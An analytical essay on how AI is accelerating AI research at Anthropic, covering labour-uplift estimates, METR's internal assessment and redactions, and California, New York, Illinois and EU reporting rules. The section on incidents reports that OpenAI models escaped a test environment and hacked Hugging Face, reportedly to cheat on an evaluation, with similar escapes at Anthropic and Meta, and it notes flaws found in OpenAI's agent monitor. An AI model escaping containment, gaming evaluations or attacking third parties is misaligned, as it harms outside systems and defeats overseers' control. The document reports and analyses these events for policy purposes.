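Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, but lines of code and hours of agent running time don't directly measure that pace. A useful intermediate quantity is labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. If the uplift is three, AI helps a company as much as if its staff could think, type and hold meetings three times as fast. Progress would speed up less than threefold, because it also depends on chips.

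A monitor can ask researchers for their uplift, infer it from what they produce, or work backwards from how fast the models are improving.

### Asking researchers

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. For a randomised trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The result was the percentage change in time:

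change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers thought they needed 20% less time, which would have made them 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times as fast. They actually needed 19% more, which made them 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 to 2.7-fold. But the bias may have changed since the trial, which used tools from early 2025. Fewer than half of the developers had previously used the main tool, a code editor called Cursor.

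METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the method. Allowing AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

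The larger problem was that some developers and tasks stayed out of the data. More developers now declined to take part because they would not do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. Such tasks would have shown the biggest gains, so the results probably understate the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

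The obvious fix is to let every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

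That is the gain from one model to the next. To get the gain over no AI, a monitor would have to multiply it by Opus 4.6's gain over no AI, and measuring that would again require people to work without AI. The pilot also used a single engineering task with an obvious score, so it is weak evidence about research that is harder to judge.

Company surveys have the further problem that staff may not all be answering the same question. Redwood Research points out that "four times as productive" could mean any of these:

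- AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, which is a labour uplift of four.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff. This is worth much less, since a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can greatly exceed the labour uplift, because people take on tasks that AI makes quick and would otherwise have skipped.

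In April 2026 Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's labour uplift was only about 1.55-fold, despite the fourfold figure in the staff poll. METR had similar complaints about the company's earlier survey of 16 people, including about its framing and its coarse questions.

### Inferring uplift from code

Records of what researchers produce don't depend on their impressions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as before, and treats research as a product of code and everything else:

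research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. Kwa also assumes, cautiously, that AI gives no help with anything except code. Other work then stays constant, and

labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Amdahl's law would give a lower answer. If half the work became eight times faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times faster. This is lower because Amdahl's law assumes each project needs a fixed amount of code, while Kwa's formula assumes that when code is faster to write, researchers can use more of it in place of some other work. For example, a researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best.

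Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. Kwa also tried a more general one, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a parameter σ sets how easily code can replace other work. The uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 as σ went from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other work, so coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of their time on it, and coding need only be about five times faster. Both cases lead to nearly the same uplift, partly by luck, because the two effects cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to the reported eightfold rise.

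The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa is unsure of this share but keeps it at one half throughout, which gives an uplift of 2.8. The formula gives 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

The most serious objections concern the eightfold figure. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. At a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase would be 4.4-fold. Kwa then adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

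Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and it still more than tripled over the next two quarters. But researchers may also be writing code of little value, such as a web page for watching an agent work, or writing code because it has become fun. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after correcting for that is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6.

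Kwa's argument depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time coding would have no use for more than twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence that the proportions aren't fixed. A sceptic could instead assume that they are fixed and conclude that most of the new code is of little use. Counting lines can't show which view is right, but Anthropic could help by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and letting someone assess a sample of the code. Kwa estimates that the speed-up is about 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

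### Working backwards from progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Cotra asks how much faster researchers must be working to double the rate of improvement.

The method is easiest to follow with invented figures. Suppose that before AI helped much, a company's training compute grew fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute therefore grew 12-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 12 × 12 = 144-fold. If training compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 144 ÷ 4 = 36-fold. To compare that with the old threefold growth, take logarithms, so that each equal multiplication counts as an equal step:

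ln 36 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.3

Efficiency must improve 3.3 times as fast to make overall progress twice as fast, because training compute, the other source of progress, has not sped up. Cotra's own assumptions give a required efficiency speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas form again:

research output = labour^a × experiment compute^(1−a)

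If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a is one half. If experiment compute also keeps to its old path, then

labour uplift = 3.3^(1/a) = 3.3² ≈ 11

Researchers would have to be working about 11 times as fast to double the pace of progress. That figure is very sensitive to a, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research uses 0.55 but considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the same invented growth rates, the uplift needed would be:

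| Acceleration factor | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 51 | 11 | 5.4 |
| 3 | about 300 | 31 | 11 |

The required uplift also depends on how past progress is split between compute and efficiency. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of that progress to efficiency gains from better methods, so efficiency has to improve only 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. With an exponent of 0.55, this requires the roughly fivefold uplift that Redwood considers sufficient, which is half the figure in the worked example.

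The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the more general CES form, which allows for harder limits. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, even infinitely fast researchers could only double research output while experiment compute stayed on its old path. The doubling of progress in the worked example requires 3.3 times the original output, so under these assumptions no labour uplift, however large, could explain it on its own.

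Cotra first estimates the uplift at four to nine, allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. That would be enough to start a doubling but not to keep it going, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. With the number of human researchers growing at about its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the doubling. Cotra therefore settles on about ten, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

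Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support, because reports like these have been too high before and reasonable values of *a* would have produced anything from about 5 to 50.

A better check is to run Kwa's estimate forwards through the same formulas. With a at one half, an uplift of 2.8 makes efficiency improve about 1.7 times as fast, and

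(ln 4 + 1.7 × ln 3) ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.3

With the invented growth rates, Kwa's uplift would therefore speed up progress by about 30%, whereas METR measured 90%. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the code figures are from the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic has since used stronger models. Some may come from AI's help with work other than coding. The rest would have to come from causes other than AI.

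### What else could have sped things up

To work out how much AI has sped up a company's research, a monitor has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI. Companies can also move faster by hiring more people, buying more chips and finding new ways of training, such as the expansion of reinforcement learning that probably sped up progress in 2024. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

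Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below half.

In the worked example, research output had to be 3.3 times as high as before. With experiment compute on its old path, that required a labour uplift of 11. But if the company has also raised experiment compute to 3.3 times its old path, a labour uplift of 3.3 is enough, and each input accounts for half of the increase. Progress is equally fast in both cases, but an observer could tell them apart from the company's records of experiment compute.

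Those records still wouldn't settle how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. The company may have bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers so much faster, in which case AI could reasonably get credit for both the chips and the faster researchers. A regulator deciding whether to limit compute would want the two counted separately, since chips are the part it could restrict.

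Efficiency gains can also come from training bigger models, because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion this causes in measured gains is small if companies measure every few months, as they probably do. It would be larger for an analyst who compared models of very different sizes, as outsiders often have to.

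### What to state beside the figure

The first step is to choose a baseline, which can change the figure a lot. If a company's models gained 10 points on a capability index in one year, 15 in the next and 30 in the third, progress in the third year was three times as fast as in the first year, but only twice as fast as in the second. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. AI was already helping with research by the end of that period, so a comparison with it could understate AI's total effect.

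The monitor also has to say what its speed-up figure measures, because a headline could use any of several figures for the same company in the same year. In the worked example, progress was twice as fast, efficiency improved 3.3 times as fast, and researchers worked 11 times as fast.

The speed-up figure also depends on assumptions about the growth rates of compute and efficiency, the exponent on labour, and how staffing and experiment compute changed over the period, as well as on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

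Finally, the figure needs an interval that reflects those choices as well as statistical noise. According to Lorica, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Converting an acceleration factor to labour uplift widens the range. In the worked example, an acceleration between 1.5 and 3 implies an uplift between 4.5 and 31 if labour and compute matter equally, and between 2.9 and about 300 if the exponent could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Unless a monitor has company data that narrows the exponent's range, it would do better to publish the acceleration factor without the uplift.

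## Letting outside assessors into a company

A high-access assessment is one way to get the company data that would narrow these ranges. An outside group sees non-public data, interviews staff or uses internal tools, and then publishes its conclusions. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace came from such an assessment.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR its forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling the access unprecedented.

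Lorica notes that METR could not move freely through Anthropic's internal systems. METR also did not try out the unreleased models. It had not asked to, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and it worked from records and interviews instead. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of the staff, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

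### From benchmark scores to "about twice as fast"

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

The newer internal models affected this result by making a lasting change of pace look more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that an observer who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace.

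The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Varying that assumption produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The size of a point depends on the formula, which is the problem Lewis raised about Epoch AI's index. Suppose one new model raises the best score on a test from 50% to 67%, and a later one raises it from 95% to 97.5%. If task difficulties follow a logistic distribution, as the formula for Epoch AI's index in effect assumes, the two rises are worth the same number of points. If they follow a normal distribution, which has fewer tasks at the extremes, the second rise is worth about 30% less. If all the earlier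 gains had come in the middle of the test and all the recent ones near the top, an acceleration of 1.9 on the first scale would be only about 1.3 on the second. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so more of the evidence now comes from the top of the range, where the choice of distribution makes the most difference.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, it suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the broader comparison could be misleading. Only the first explanation supports the lower estimate, so the 1.4 is a reason for caution but not clearly a better estimate.

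METR's headline conclusion was a judgement based on more than the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. For instance, an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the later change look bigger than it was. The conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about open-ended work such as deciding what to try next.

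METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. That makes them less likely to have interpreted the ambiguous evidence the way they hoped to.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation, but its interviews found no consensus among Anthropic's staff on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

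METR's 80% is therefore a subjective estimate, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. A simple interpretation is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace. If the company is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI adds about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2, so without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Readers of the public assessment can't fully check either METR's figure or Tadepalli's lower one.

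The informal staff reports of a twelvefold gain came from polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff used emoji to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People who get the most out of AI may be the most likely to vote.

For now, the acceleration seems to come mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so readers have little basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

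### Who set the terms

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence and could decline individual requests. METR still received more evidence than it had expected.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable. This split matters because, if AI speeds up research in general, it helps to show whether safety work gets its share of the benefit. The decision shows that a company can remove a question from an assessment even when the assessor chooses the methods. It is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, because METR had not reached any conclusion on the question.

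METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. A more awkward conflict involved a team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Similar conflicts are likely to recur, since the people who can assess a leading AI company are often people it would like to hire.

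Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But an assessor that takes no money still needs the company to invite it back. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

### The cost of the redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

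Outsiders would need some of those figures to narrow their estimates of labour uplift.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a strong reason to withhold a training method, which a competitor could copy. It is a weaker reason to withhold a total such as the yearly gain in efficiency, because a competitor could learn from it how well Anthropic was doing but not how to match it. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

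That reliance matters more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together. A trusted assessor could simply have reported a single clear measurement, but when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, it helps to have more than one group of them examine it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an assessor wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of the assessor's difficult judgement calls. Publication would also help outsiders judge the assessors. If assessors published only their verdicts, a company could pick a friendly assessor and few people could tell.

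Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible, because assessors are short of staff and companies have intellectual property to protect. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra's case for transparency is strongest for evidence about safety practices, where one benefit is that competitors can copy what works. But Anthropic says it wants to prevent competitors from copying methods for building more capable models.

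### Checking the company's own risk reports

METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its models, which takes less access than a full investigation. In May, METR published its review of the February 2026 report. Besides the weakness of the staff survey, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer from one of the 16 people surveyed as a "no".

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It accepted the claim on other grounds, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports since its release that the model had automated a key field of research. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, give them more finely graded answer choices and report indicators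 that would change earlier.

METR published one review of the version of the report it first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had changed. Neither review could make up for the evidence missing from the report. Anthropic had relied heavily on internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration but published neither, and METR did not examine whether it was right to leave them out.

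METR could compare the public version of the August report with a private one. The public version said only that the speed-up was less than a factor of two, while the private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

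Anthropic's public statement was accurate and consistent with the company's belief that the true figure was probably lower. But the threshold in Anthropic's own policy is a doubling, so readers needed to know how close the company was to it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" didn't tell them, because it could equally have meant 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

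That review came out on November 5, nearly three months after the report. By then Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. The policy also requires that the doubling be plausibly due to AI rather than more compute or other inputs. The redacted reasons for the 80% figure are therefore relevant to whether Anthropic has reached its threshold.

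### Whether staff can talk to assessors

Interviews are useful only if employees know what they may tell an assessor, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how badly this can go wrong. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

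The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the problem was described as one of how to communicate with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone whose job includes talking to an assessor could still break a rule about how to pass on confidential material. The dispute may harm future assessments whichever account is right, because employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the assessor beforehand which subjects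 staff may discuss and through which channels, and by giving every interviewee a copy.

### Making assessments repeatable

To see whether the pace of AI research and development is changing, a monitor needs to repeat the same measurement on comparable terms, but the terms of METR's work varied a great deal in 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents that companies use internally. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether.

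| METR's work | What METR could use | Company's power over the text | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies (February to March) | Information from all four | Redaction | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Review on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment (November) | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
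| Review on automated research (November) | Private risk report and internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Some details, with every important redaction described |

A company's formal rights over an outside assessment are a poor guide to how much the public will learn from it. Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it, while it removed most of the key evidence from the acceleration assessment, over which it had less power. The most likely explanation is that the deeper METR looked, the more it found that was worth keeping from competitors.

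Jurkovic and colleagues expected future terms to differ. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members get company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk.

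Better access alone doesn't make the results comparable. Fixed terms could specify the data a company must supply every time, set a deadline for publication and let someone other than the company make the final decision on disputed redactions. They could also fix the baseline and a core set of benchmarks. Without these, if METR's estimate rose from 1.9 to 2.5 next year, readers would not know whether Anthropic had sped up or METR had measured something else.

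Seeing other developers' internal models would help METR interpret the Anthropic result, because it might show whether Anthropic is unusually fast now or was unusually slow before. The pilot study suggests that companies will take part, though it examined misalignment, not the pace of research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge is easier to drop than a legal duty, and some proposals would require companies to accept auditors.

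The labour needed is modest. An assessment by two and a half people over eleven weeks takes about 27 person-weeks, so assessing four companies twice a year would require roughly five full-time people. Finding enough qualified people without conflicts of interest may be harder than paying them.

Having more than one assessor would also help. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations. Most of these arrangements seem likely to divide the work by subject, but two groups could also study the same question. Anthropic could show both groups the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment and ask each to estimate AI's share of the acceleration before seeing the other's answer. If one group said 80% and the other 40%, readers would learn how much the figure depends on judgement without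 Anthropic having to publish any of the evidence.

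## What the law already requires companies to report

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, either in force or about to take effect, require frontier developers to report, whereas outside assessors need a company's permission to look inside it. These laws mostly concern the harm a model might do. None requires a company to state how much of its research is done by AI, or whether that research has sped up.

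A hypothetical case can show what each of these laws requires companies to report. In this case, a large developer in California has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model it has not released. The model does half of the company's research, progress is twice as fast as a year ago, and there has been no accident.

### A federal rule, since repealed

The United States briefly had a national reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that were using, or planning to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters'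 locations and computing power.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No federal reporting requirement has replaced it, and the 2026 federal testing framework is voluntary.

Under the order, the developer in the test case would have had to report the training run, and probably its largest clusters, but not what the model did afterwards. This information would still have been useful, because outsiders now have to guess the size of training runs. California and New York kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but don't require companies to report compute figures.

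### California's quarterly summaries

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

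A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also publish a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. This report is due only when the company deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require one.

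Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its conclusions about any catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including models it has not released. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, and it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't mention faster research. A company could reasonably discuss it as something that makes loss of control more likely, but could also leave it out.

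The public can't see the summaries. Late amendments removed assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). The final law exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly lets officials share incident reports and employees' complaints with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the internal-use summaries, so even other parts of government may never learn what is in them.

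### When an incident counts

California also requires developers to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In the test case, no incident has occurred, so the developer has nothing to report.

The law's reporting threshold is high enough to miss some serious events. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California said the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed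 similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

The wording of the law suggests why. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape like OpenAI's could arguably fit, but the developer makes the first judgement. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, has since asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

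### Employees who want to speak up

An employee might report what a company leaves out. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, give whoever uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

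Employees who are covered have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may cover few people, because they apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who supervises automated research and sees its pace double would probably fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but a doubling of the pace of research is not a violation.

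SB 53 protects employees only when they report to certain people, and outside evaluators such as METR are not among them. Korbak described talking to METR as the issue behind the October dismissals at OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines frontier models and large developers as California does and requires the same summaries of internal-use risk.

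Some of New York's changes could matter to a monitor. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to say so. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security. The office could use that report to describe an industry-wide acceleration without naming a company, but only if developers had mentioned acceleration in their summaries.

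Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The listed items concern ownership and contact details, but the act also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". That might allow the office to ask about research automation, although a developer could object that the statement is meant to identify companies, not to describe their work.

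Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Unlike California's law, the final act has no whistleblower protection (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

Illinois followed with its own AI safety law on July 6, 2026. It is the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The whistleblower rules and a required disclosure to the state take effect on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

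In the test case, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer had kept any promises in its framework about internal use. The auditor could check promises about the pace of research only if the framework included them.

### What the EU's code asks

The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act's duties for these companies began on August 2, 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the company must also assess and reduce that risk. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

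A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model reaches the market, and update the report as the model or its risks change. They publish at most a summary of the report.

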